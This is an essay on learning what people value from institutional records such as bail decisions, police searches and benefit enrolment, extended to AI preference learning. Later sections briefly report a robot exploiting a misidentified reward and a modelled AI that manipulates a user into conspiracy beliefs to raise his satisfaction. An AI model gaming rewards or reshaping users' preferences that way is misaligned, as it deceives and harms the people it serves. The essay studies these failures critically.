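Bail judges in New York City work rotating shifts, so chance largely determines whether a defendant appears before a strict judge or a lenient one. Over many cases, both kinds of judge see similar defendants. If one jails 30% of defendants before trial and the other 15%, the difference comes from the judges.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studies judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law, these judges should consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this risk, using data on 758,027 defendants. The judges released 48.5% of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those they released missed a court date. A learner might infer that the judges tolerate a lot of risk.

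If so, a stricter judge should start by jailing the riskiest people whom a lenient judge would release. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more people than the most lenient fifth. They could have made all those extra detentions by jailing everyone in the riskiest 12%, but only a third came from that group. Stricter judges had a detention rate 13 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. If they had followed the algorithm's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points. Many of the risky releases therefore look like mistakes about who was risky.

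Judges could have had good reasons that aren't in the data. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions. Releasing defendants in the order it predicted gave better results than the judges' actual decisions, so the judges' departures from their usual pattern were mostly noise. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. But these tests define a mistake by the law's aim. A judge who is reluctant to jail parents of young children will also depart from the risk ranking, and her mercy may count as an error.

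### Equal treatment of equal risks

Random assignment can also show whether judges treat similar defendants equally. Suppose a judge releases 80% of the defendants who would behave well and 50% of those who wouldn't, whatever their race. If 30% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants would misbehave, she will release 71% of white defendants and 68% of Black defendants, a gap that comes entirely from the difference in risk.

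A researcher who knew the average risks could discover this. Of every 100 white defendants, the judge releases 56 who then behave well. Since 70 would behave well if released, she releases 56/70, or 80%, of that group. The same calculation for Black defendants gives 48/60, also 80%. But nobody observes the average risks directly, because jailed defendants have no chance to misbehave.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) compared judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, separately for white and Black defendants. For example, if judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct by 26%, 28% and 30% of the people they release, extending the line to a judge who releases everyone would give an average risk of 32%. The study used 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges.

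Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants in the same courts at the same times. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 4.2 points, or 62% of the total, by the most conservative estimate. The rest reflected a difference in average misconduct risk, which the researchers estimated at 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

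The method relies on extending the line correctly. It also needs an exclusion restriction, as the PROGRESA study did, which here means that a judge affects misconduct only by deciding whom to release. Both assumptions are reasonable for New York, where some judges release nearly everyone and bail judges make only this one decision. New arrests also depend on the police, which is a bigger problem for a value learner. Arnold and colleagues note that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could be one cause of the difference in risk, and their method takes that difference as given. They also measure the effects of judges' decisions, which may differ from what the judges intended.

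### Changes in the rules

A new rule can change what people do, or what officials record, before anyone's preferences have had time to change. Suppose a benefits office stops requiring a specialist's letter, and monthly claims rise from 300 to 420. In a neighbouring area that keeps the requirement, claims rise 10%, from 200 to 220. At that growth rate, the first office could have expected about 330 claims under the old rule, so the requirement had been keeping away about 90 people a month who wanted the benefit enough to apply if no letter was needed.

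This reasoning assumes that demand would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both places. It fails if the office dropped the letter because local demand was already rising, or if news of the change told people about a benefit they hadn't heard of. In the second case, the 90 people wanted the benefit, but the letter wasn't what had stopped them.

Evan Rose (2021), as described by Arnold and colleagues, studied a reform that sharply reduced imprisonment for technical probation violations, such as missing an appointment. The racial gap in imprisonment almost disappeared, while the gap in reoffending didn't grow significantly. A learner that treated imprisonment before the reform as a sign of danger to the public would have attributed the effect of a rule to a difference between people.

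A fixed cut-off can be as informative as a reform, since people just above and just below it should be similar. In Florida, the fine for speeding jumps at 10 miles per hour over the limit. Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, found that highway patrol officers wrote many tickets for exactly 9 miles per hour over because they lowered the recorded speed as a favour. Officers did this less often for minority drivers, and the study estimated that 42% of officers discriminated.

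The cluster of tickets at 9 miles per hour over the limit is evidence about the officers only if drivers weren't aiming for that speed themselves. Some officers wrote hardly any such tickets, which suggests that drivers weren't. At other cut-offs, the people in the records may change their own behavior or what they report. If claims cluster just below an income limit, claimants may be working fewer hours or underreporting their earnings, which would make those just below the limit no longer comparable with those just above it. Even a valid comparison covers only people near the cut-off, so the Florida tickets provide little evidence about how officers treat someone driving 40 miles per hour over the limit.

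### Judging a standard by its results

Without random assignment or a useful rule change, researchers may still be able to infer the standard behind decisions from their results. The economist Gary Becker proposed this approach, called the outcome test, for bank loans, and researchers now often apply it to police searches. As with the Texas searches in the previous section, a lower success rate for one group suggests that officers search its members on weaker grounds.

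But an officer's standard determines what happens in borderline cases, while the success rate is an average over everyone searched. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example where every white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and every Black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, so they find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers. The outcome test would indicate discrimination against Black drivers, although the officers apply the same standard to everyone.

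Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test to estimate the standard officers apply when deciding whether to search a driver. It assumes that officers judge each driver's chance of carrying contraband and search when that chance is above a threshold, which may differ by race. A curve describes how these chances vary within each racial group. The search rate is the share of the group above the threshold, and the success rate is the average chance among the drivers searched.

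Each group in each police department has three unknowns (the curve's average, its spread and the threshold) but only two observed rates. With four groups and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates. The test assumes that a curve's average and spread each depend on only two numbers, one for the driver's race and one for the department. This reduces the unknowns to 606.

The researchers applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

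| Drivers | Search rate | Success rate | Estimated threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The success rates suggest only slight discrimination against Black drivers, but the estimated threshold for searching them is less than half the threshold for white drivers. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often (16% vs. 13%), which would suggest bias against white drivers, but the estimated search threshold was lower for Black drivers (6% vs. 9%), which suggests the opposite. One possible reason is that officers more often saw contraband in plain view when they stopped Black drivers. Those searches would raise the success rate for Black drivers without showing how officers treat borderline cases.

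The test's weakness is that it relies on assumptions about the curves. In another of the paper's examples, officers search 71% of one group and 64% of another, with success rates of 39% and 44%. These figures fit thresholds of 30% for the first group and 35% for the second, which would indicate discrimination against the first group. But if guilty people are easier to spot in the second group, the figures fit thresholds of 30% and 25% equally well, which would indicate discrimination against the second.

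Gaebler and Goel (2024) acknowledge in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that the threshold test is sensitive to the form of the model. Their alternative test reports discrimination only if officers search a group more often and find contraband on its members less often. They prove that this conclusion is correct if the group's share of the people with a given chance of carrying contraband either always rises or always falls as that chance increases. This condition held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and policing.

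In 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022, the test indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32. It was inconclusive for nearly all the others. It would also be inconclusive for Black drivers in Raleigh, which seems right if one doesn't trust the curves. But the test can still be wrong if guilt is much easier to detect in one group, or if officers falsify their records. Texas troopers recorded Hispanic drivers as white after failed searches, which could have invalidated every test of this kind.

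### Bounds

Sometimes an analyst can justify only a range of answers. The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach, known as partial identification, since around 1990. The analyst first works out what the data imply without any assumptions about the missing part, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range.

The office described in an earlier section serves 1,000 people and has records of 300 who want a service, so the true share who want it could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. The range is 70 points wide because 70% of the people have no record.

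Two common shortcuts hide this range because each gives only one end of it. Assuming that nobody without a record wants the service gives 30%. Assuming that people without a record resemble those on file, a standard way to fill gaps in data, gives 100%, because everyone on file wants the service.

Now suppose the office assumes that at least half of the people who want the service come forward. At most 600 people can then want it, so the range shrinks to between 30% and 60%. Someone who thinks that only a third come forward can reject this assumption and see that the upper limit goes back up to 90%. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes another kind of assumption, which limits how far the missing people can differ from a group that researchers have observed. If a survey found that 45% of people in a similar district wanted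 the service, and the office assumed that its own district differed by at most 10 points, the range would be 35% to 55%.

Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges, but fewer people will believe them. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026), he criticises researchers who avoid this trade-off by reporting a single number based on assumptions they can't defend. He also sees no good reason to think that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the most likely.

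Critics usually object that bounds are too wide to use. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave them up because the results were so conservative. In the bail data, without assumptions about jailed defendants, average risk could be anywhere from 20.4% to 43.7% for white defendants and from 23.1% to 53.6% for Black defendants, so either group could be riskier. Arnold and colleagues narrowed these ranges by using judges who jailed few people. Without extrapolating beyond the data, they found that at a release rate of 90%, a racial gap in release rates of between 4 and 7 percentage points remained for defendants of equal risk.

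### Asking people outside the record

A victimisation survey asks a sample of the public about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025), Americans reported 73% of robberies, 69% of aggravated assaults, 40% of simple assaults and 24% of rapes and sexual assaults to the police. If a police force received reports of 730 robberies and 240 rapes, these rates would imply about 1,000 of each.

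The correction assumes that the survey's rates apply to that force, but they may not, because reporting differs between places and changes over time. At the 63% reporting rate for robbery in the previous section's older survey figures, the same 730 reports would imply about 1,160 robberies. The survey and the police must also use the same definition of "robbery", and victims must be willing to tell an interviewer what they didn't tell an officer. Changing the questions can affect the answers too. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* explains that the Bureau of Justice Statistics ran its old and redesigned questionnaires side by side in 2024.

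Surveys also miss people. Dominitz and Manski point out that the response rate for the main US household employment survey fell from nearly 90% to 67.1% in about a decade, and that recent American election polls often get answers from fewer than 2% of the people they contact. If a third of a sample doesn't answer, the worst-case range for any yes-or-no question is about 33 points wide. Surveys are useful mainly because their gaps have different causes from the gaps in the institution's records. Someone who avoids the police may still talk to an interviewer, but people who avoid all officials will be missing from both the survey and the records.

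### Whose values do these methods recover?

A benefits office could use all five methods and still not know what the public wants.

| Method | What the office could learn | What it still wouldn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigning files to caseworkers at random | How much a refusal depends on the caseworker | Whether people who never applied want the benefit |
| Studying a rule change | How many people a requirement kept away | What the people who still don't apply want |
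| Testing outcomes | Whether caseworkers demand stronger evidence from some groups | How much evidence the public thinks they should demand |
| Calculating bounds | How much the files leave open | Where in the range the truth lies |
| Linking files to a survey | How many entitled people are missing | Why they are missing, unless the survey asks |

Random assignment and outcome tests mostly identify officials' standards, while linked surveys mostly identify errors in the record. Even a perfect estimate of officials' standards wouldn't show what the public wants. If North Carolina's officers do search white drivers when the chance of contraband reaches 15% and Black drivers when it reaches 7%, residents might prefer a threshold of 15% or 50% for everyone, or no searches without a warrant. The records of the 4.5 million stops don't include residents' views on this.

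Knowing the standard still rules out some wrong explanations. If similar claims fail 40% of the time with one caseworker and 20% with another, a learner should not attribute the difference to the claimants. A change in the rules provides more direct evidence of what people want because they respond to it themselves, as they did to the letters in Pennsylvania and California. But their response shows only whether they want the benefit enough to accept the remaining burden. Learning what else they want requires asking them, so a survey that includes questions about priorities can reveal more than one that only counts missing cases.

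### Causal approaches to preference learning

AI researchers have encountered a similar problem in data they collected themselves. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons between movements. A known "true" reward determined which movement was better. On new comparisons, the models picked the better movement 93% to 98% of the time. The researchers then trained the robots to maximise the learned rewards.

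| Task | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the examples showed a spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of closer to the mouth, so the robot moved it past the person's face and behind their head. This is causal confusion, where a model relies on something that merely accompanies what people want. The model still scored well in testing because the test examples had the same pattern as the training examples. Similarly, a model that predicts an office's decisions almost perfectly may have learned only which forms tend to accompany a strong claim.

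More recently, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applied causal inference to this problem. It treats the answers a chatbot user sees like the treatments in a medical trial, and the user's choice like the outcome. Predicting what people would choose among other answers requires two main assumptions. The first is that no hidden factor influences both which answers people see and which they prefer. The second is that every relevant combination of features has some chance of appearing in the data.

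Ordinary chatbot data can easily violate the first assumption, because users write their own prompts. For example, doctors may like the jargon-filled answers they get to their specialised questions, but this isn't evidence that other users would.

The researchers tested the problem on a dataset where some users judge answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In the original data, each aim always goes with its own type of prompt. When a user with one aim judged answers to the other type of prompt, three reward models trained on such data were right less than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three improved when the training data included more mismatched cases. A model trained to ignore the type of prompt did best, but the researchers had told all the models each user's aim, which real data seldom include. They conclude that developers should assign prompts and answers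 at random where possible, or ask users to explain their choices.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to solve part of the problem within the reward model. It separates the features that make an answer better from those that don't, such as length, and aims to predict reward from only the former. This suits chatbot answers, which aren't better just for being longer. It is harder to apply to institutional records because enforcement and paperwork affect what people choose. A learner has to include the length of a form in its model of behaviour but leave it out of its estimate of what claimants want.

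Even a learner that did this correctly would need data with enough variation. Suppose every rural claimant lives 40 kilometres from the nearest office, every urban claimant lives within 2, and rural people claim half as often. No algorithm could determine from these files whether rural people want the benefit less or the journey puts them off, because the files contain no rural claimant with a short journey. If the agency chose some villages by lottery and opened a branch in each, comparing their claim rates with those of the other villages would show how much of the gap was due to the journey.

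## What should a value learner do with records it cannot fully explain?

An agency often has to act before anyone can run the experiment that would explain its records. Suppose it must decide whether to keep funding a programme that few people have enrolled in. Either people don't want the programme, or the forms deter them. The records fit both explanations, and a value learner advising the agency gives each a probability of 50%.

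If people don't want the programme, cutting it gains 20, because the agency can spend the money on something else. If the forms are the problem, cutting it loses 100. Keeping it yields 0 in both cases. On average, cutting yields

0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 100 = −40

so a learner that had to decide now should keep the programme. But suppose a survey costing 5 would reveal the right explanation for certain. Half the time the agency would find that it can safely cut the programme and gain 20, and otherwise it would keep it. Asking first yields

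0.5 × 20 − 5 = 5

which is better than either cutting or keeping the programme straight away.

With these stakes, the learner should ask whenever it is between 25% and 95% confident that people don't want the programme. If it can't ask, it should cut only when it is more than 83% sure. The stakes are value judgements too, and the learner can't get them from enrolment files. If wrongly cutting the programme lost only 5, cutting at once would yield 7.5 on average, and the survey wouldn't be worth doing.

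### Certain of the wrong explanation

Now suppose the learner is certain that nobody wants the programme, when the forms are actually deterring people. It expects 20 from cutting the programme and only 15 from paying for a survey and then cutting it, because it is certain the survey would not change its decision. It therefore skips the survey, which would have corrected its mistake, and loses 100 by cutting the programme.

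A learner can quickly become confident in a wrong conclusion. In an earlier example, a woman didn't apply for a benefit, and a learner that ignored the effort of applying became 95% confident that she didn't want it. If it assumed that everyone felt the same way about the benefit, a second person who didn't apply would make it 99.8% confident. More records of people not applying would further increase its confidence without correcting the error.

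As a precaution, the learner can reserve some probability for explanations it hasn't thought of. If it always kept 10% for the possibility that cutting would lose 100 for some unknown reason, its confidence could never pass 90% on the files alone, and it would always ask first. The drawback is that it would occasionally run an unnecessary survey.

### Four uses for the same file

The agency can use its enrolment figures without basing its decisions entirely on them. The table lists four ways to use them, starting with the one that requires the least trust.

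| Use | What the learner does | What must be true of the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt for questions | Asks people why they haven't enrolled | The pattern is worth the cost of asking about |
| Weak evidence | Adjusts its probabilities and consults other sources | The learner knows roughly how likely the record is under each explanation, and which errors the sources share |
| Limit on action | Won't cut the programme while enrolled people object | The objections are genuine, and holding back does little harm |
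| Objective | Funds programmes according to enrolment | Enrolment tracks what people want, and still does once money depends on it |

A misleading record can still prompt a good question, but the learner may ask only where something stands out. If a programme has always had low enrolment everywhere, nothing in the files will look unusual, so the agency should also ask about some programmes chosen at random.

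Using the record as weak evidence takes more knowledge. Suppose enrolment this low is three times as likely if people don't want the programme as if the forms deter them. The learner's confidence that people don't want it should then rise from 50% to 75%, which is too low to justify a cut. Next, the learner finds that the agency has received few complaints about the programme, which also looks three times as likely if people don't want it. If the two sources were independent, its confidence should rise to 90%, enough to justify a cut if it couldn't run a survey. But people who give up on a form may not fill in another one to complain. In that case, the lack of complaints adds almost no evidence, and the learner's confidence should stay close to 75%.

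A limit requires more trust in the records because a single record can override everything else the learner knows. Using one is reasonable when a false alarm does little harm. If 50 enrolled people object to a cut and half of them turn out not to mind, waiting has done the agency little harm. A limit is less reasonable when waiting also hurts people, as when objections from current tenants block new housing. The learner can't treat a lack of objections as permission, since people may not object for the same reasons they don't apply.

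A learner that uses enrolment as its objective loses the other checks. It no longer tries to infer what enrolment is evidence of, and it counts a higher figure as success even if officials raise it by enrolling people who didn't ask.

### Asking officials

Real sources are imperfect, unlike the survey in the example. If the survey were right only 80% of the time, it would be worthless here, because even after a negative result the learner would be only 80% sure that people don't want the programme, and still shouldn't cut it. The survey would have to be right about 92% of the time to be worth its cost.

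An agency could instead ask its own officials what they are trying to achieve. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to do this for housing allocation in Los Angeles. More than 66,000 people were homeless there on any given night, and 22,769 housing units had become available over the previous year. Officials at the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority agreed that the existing allocation system didn't serve clear policy aims. They found it very hard to state all their priorities, but they could choose between two policies.

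The method therefore has an official compare two policies at a time. It selects the comparisons that most improve its final recommendation in the worst case, rather than those that would reveal the official's values most precisely. Suppose policy A scores 8 for keeping people housed and 2 for racial equality, while policy B scores 6 for both. If the official gives housing a weight of w and equality 1 − w, she should prefer B whenever w is below 2/3. If those are the only policies available, learning whether w is 0.3 or 0.5 would not change the recommendation.

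Institutional records play a smaller role here than in most value learning. The researchers used files on 22,165 homeless adults to estimate the outcomes of each of 25 possible policies, such as how many people would still have housing a year later and how this would differ by race, age and gender. The officials' answers would then supply the values, so the researchers would not have to infer what officials want from whom they housed in the past.

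The estimates still assume that the files contain whatever determined who got which kind of housing. Vayanos and colleagues think this mostly holds, but report that staff sometimes overrode a person's official vulnerability score after discussing the case. The study also put its questions to simulated decision-makers rather than real officials. With 50 who answered consistently, the method always found the best of the 25 policies within seven questions. When the answers contained some errors, it found one of the top six. Real officials may give the answers they would be comfortable defending in public, and even sincere answers would reveal the officials' values, which may differ from those of homeless people.

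### Asking the public

Members of the public may refuse to weigh lives against money. GiveWell, which recommends charities, needs to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that give poor people money. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes surveys for GiveWell in Kenya and India in 2025. Interviewers asked how many extra people would have to receive cash before a respondent would choose a cash programme over one that saved one more child's life. In Kenya, about a quarter said that no number would be enough.

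The result was much the same in 2019. The researchers gave people more time to think and checked that they understood the question, but neither these nor other changes made the answers more consistent. When the alternative to cash was family planning for a young woman who wasn't yet pregnant, nearly everyone refused to trade, although IDinsight calls the results on such newer questions preliminary.

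A respondent may refuse because they believe no amount of money matters as much as a child's life, or because they object to being asked to put a price on one. How the analyst interprets refusals affects the result. Suppose 25 of 100 people refuse. If the analyst treats refusals as the highest possible value, the median lies between the 50th and 51st lowest answers. If the analyst drops them, the median falls to the 38th lowest answer, and a child's life appears to be worth less because the people who valued it most are missing. Dropping refusals therefore creates another selection problem, even though the data was collected specifically to learn people's values.

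IDinsight recommends group deliberation exercises, which may be closer to how people make real decisions. Someone who refuses a trade-off could explain why, and might suggest an option the survey left out. But a meeting reaches far fewer people than a survey, and those who found the programme's forms too difficult may not come. Participants may also adopt the view of whoever speaks most confidently, so the agency should record their views before and after the discussion.

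### Thick models of value

A better conversation won't help much if the learner reduces it to a ranking. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that both AI systems and institutions need "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about that include reasons and social context and try to exclude things like addictions and passing fads. Their example of what goes wrong without such models is a social media company that loses more of what a user wants at each step. The user wants meaningful connection, the platform records engagement, managers count daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue.

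Proponents of thick models of value don't think stating values in plain text solves the problem. A public consultation on how an AI system should behave produced the principle "The AI should be fun", which gives little guidance in any particular case. An instruction to "be helpful" doesn't settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. A thick model would also describe how helpfulness relates to learning and honesty.

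Edelman and colleagues describe one working method, Moral Graph Elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord and others developed. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Someone who first wants the chatbot to quote the Bible against abortion may, on reflection, care about the girl's chance to talk to a mentor she trusts. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by following one value over another in that situation. These judgements form a graph, from which an algorithm picks the values that people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

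That figure is good evidence that people accept the method, but it doesn't show whether the graph captures what they value. The interviewer could also influence the answers. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that long conversations with an AI system make it hard to separate people's own preferences from suggestions they merely accepted. They also list "still mostly theoretical" among the weaknesses of thick models.

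Another difficulty is that someone has to decide what counts as a value. The researchers compare their approach to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but not its content. But one version they discuss would exclude "acquiring wealth" because it is only a means to something else. A claimant who says she wants money would have to explain what it is for. Her answer might help an agency design a better programme, but she may reasonably feel it is none of the agency's business.

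### When the learned values run the office

So far the learner has only observed the institution that produces the records. Once the institution follows the learner's advice, new records partly reflect that advice. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. For example, a crime forecast can send more police to an area, where they record more crime because they are there. Something similar could happen in a benefits office.

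Suppose an agency staffs its branches according to a system's enrolment predictions, and each year's enrolment rate is 20% plus half the predicted rate. If the system predicts 30%, then 35% enrol. After retraining, it predicts 35%, and 37.5% enrol. The figures settle at 40%, where the prediction matches enrolment. An auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong. Yet if the agency had staffed its branches for everyone, 70% would have enrolled. *Performative Prediction* (Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) proved that repeated retraining settles in this way under certain conditions, including that predictions don't affect the data too strongly. It also showed that the point where retraining settles needn't be the best one.

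In this example only the staffing changes, but the system may also change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by letting a person's reward function depend on a mental state that the AI system can influence. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth 100. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, since −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the 0 it gets by leaving him alone.

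An agency system that minimises complaints could have a similar effect by teaching people to expect less. Their preferences would then be adaptive, like those of the women in Andhra Pradesh, and their later files would show that they were satisfied.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count and find problems with all of them. The table lists five of these ways.

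| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Objections the person had earlier count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The system holds people to wants they might have outgrown |
| The person as they would have been without the system | The system can't aim to improve on how people would have changed anyway |
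| Every version of the person, who must all find the system's actions at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only permitted choice |

Learning only from files that predate the system means relying on the values people held before it influenced them. Retraining on new files may not fix this, because people the system has already influenced may confirm that they like things as they are.

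The last rule in the table is the most cautious. A similar rule, which allows an action only if it is worthwhile under every competing explanation, can block actions that are worthwhile on average. Suppose simplifying the programme's forms costs 1 and gains 40 if the forms are the problem, but gains nothing if people don't want the programme. If the two explanations are equally likely, the average net gain is 19. The rule would still forbid the change because the agency would lose 1 under the second explanation.

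Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. An agency can at least measure how the system influences what people want by leaving some randomly chosen branches without the system. If people in the two groups of branches come to want different things, the system probably contributed, but the agency will still have to decide whether the change is good.

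### What European law will require

*Article 10* of the European Union's AI Act will require developers to examine some of these problems when they train "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and public benefits. Developers must have suitable practices for considering where their data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, look for gaps and check for bias, especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

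For systems that continue to learn in use, the European Commission's *Article 15* also requires developers to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will feed back into the system, or reduce it as far as possible.

These are sensible requirements, and the duty to state assumptions is the most useful for value learning. A developer who had to write "we assume that people who don't apply don't want the benefit" might notice the mistake. If they didn't, complete, error-free data wouldn't correct it. The hospital algorithm in an earlier section used accurate spending records and still underestimated Black patients' needs. The choice of whom the data should represent also matters, because a dataset could represent a programme's applicants perfectly and still leave out everyone whom the forms had deterred.

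Because of the postponement, developers don't have to comply yet. The rules will apply to hiring, policing and similar uses from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They will apply to high-risk AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

Even then, the rules may not cover the decision about the programme with low enrolment. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of high-risk benefit systems that concern decisions about individual people, such as one that recommends whether a person should receive unemployment benefit or one that flags applications for possible fraud. A system that advised an agency to close a whole programme could affect everyone enrolled without assessing anyone's eligibility.
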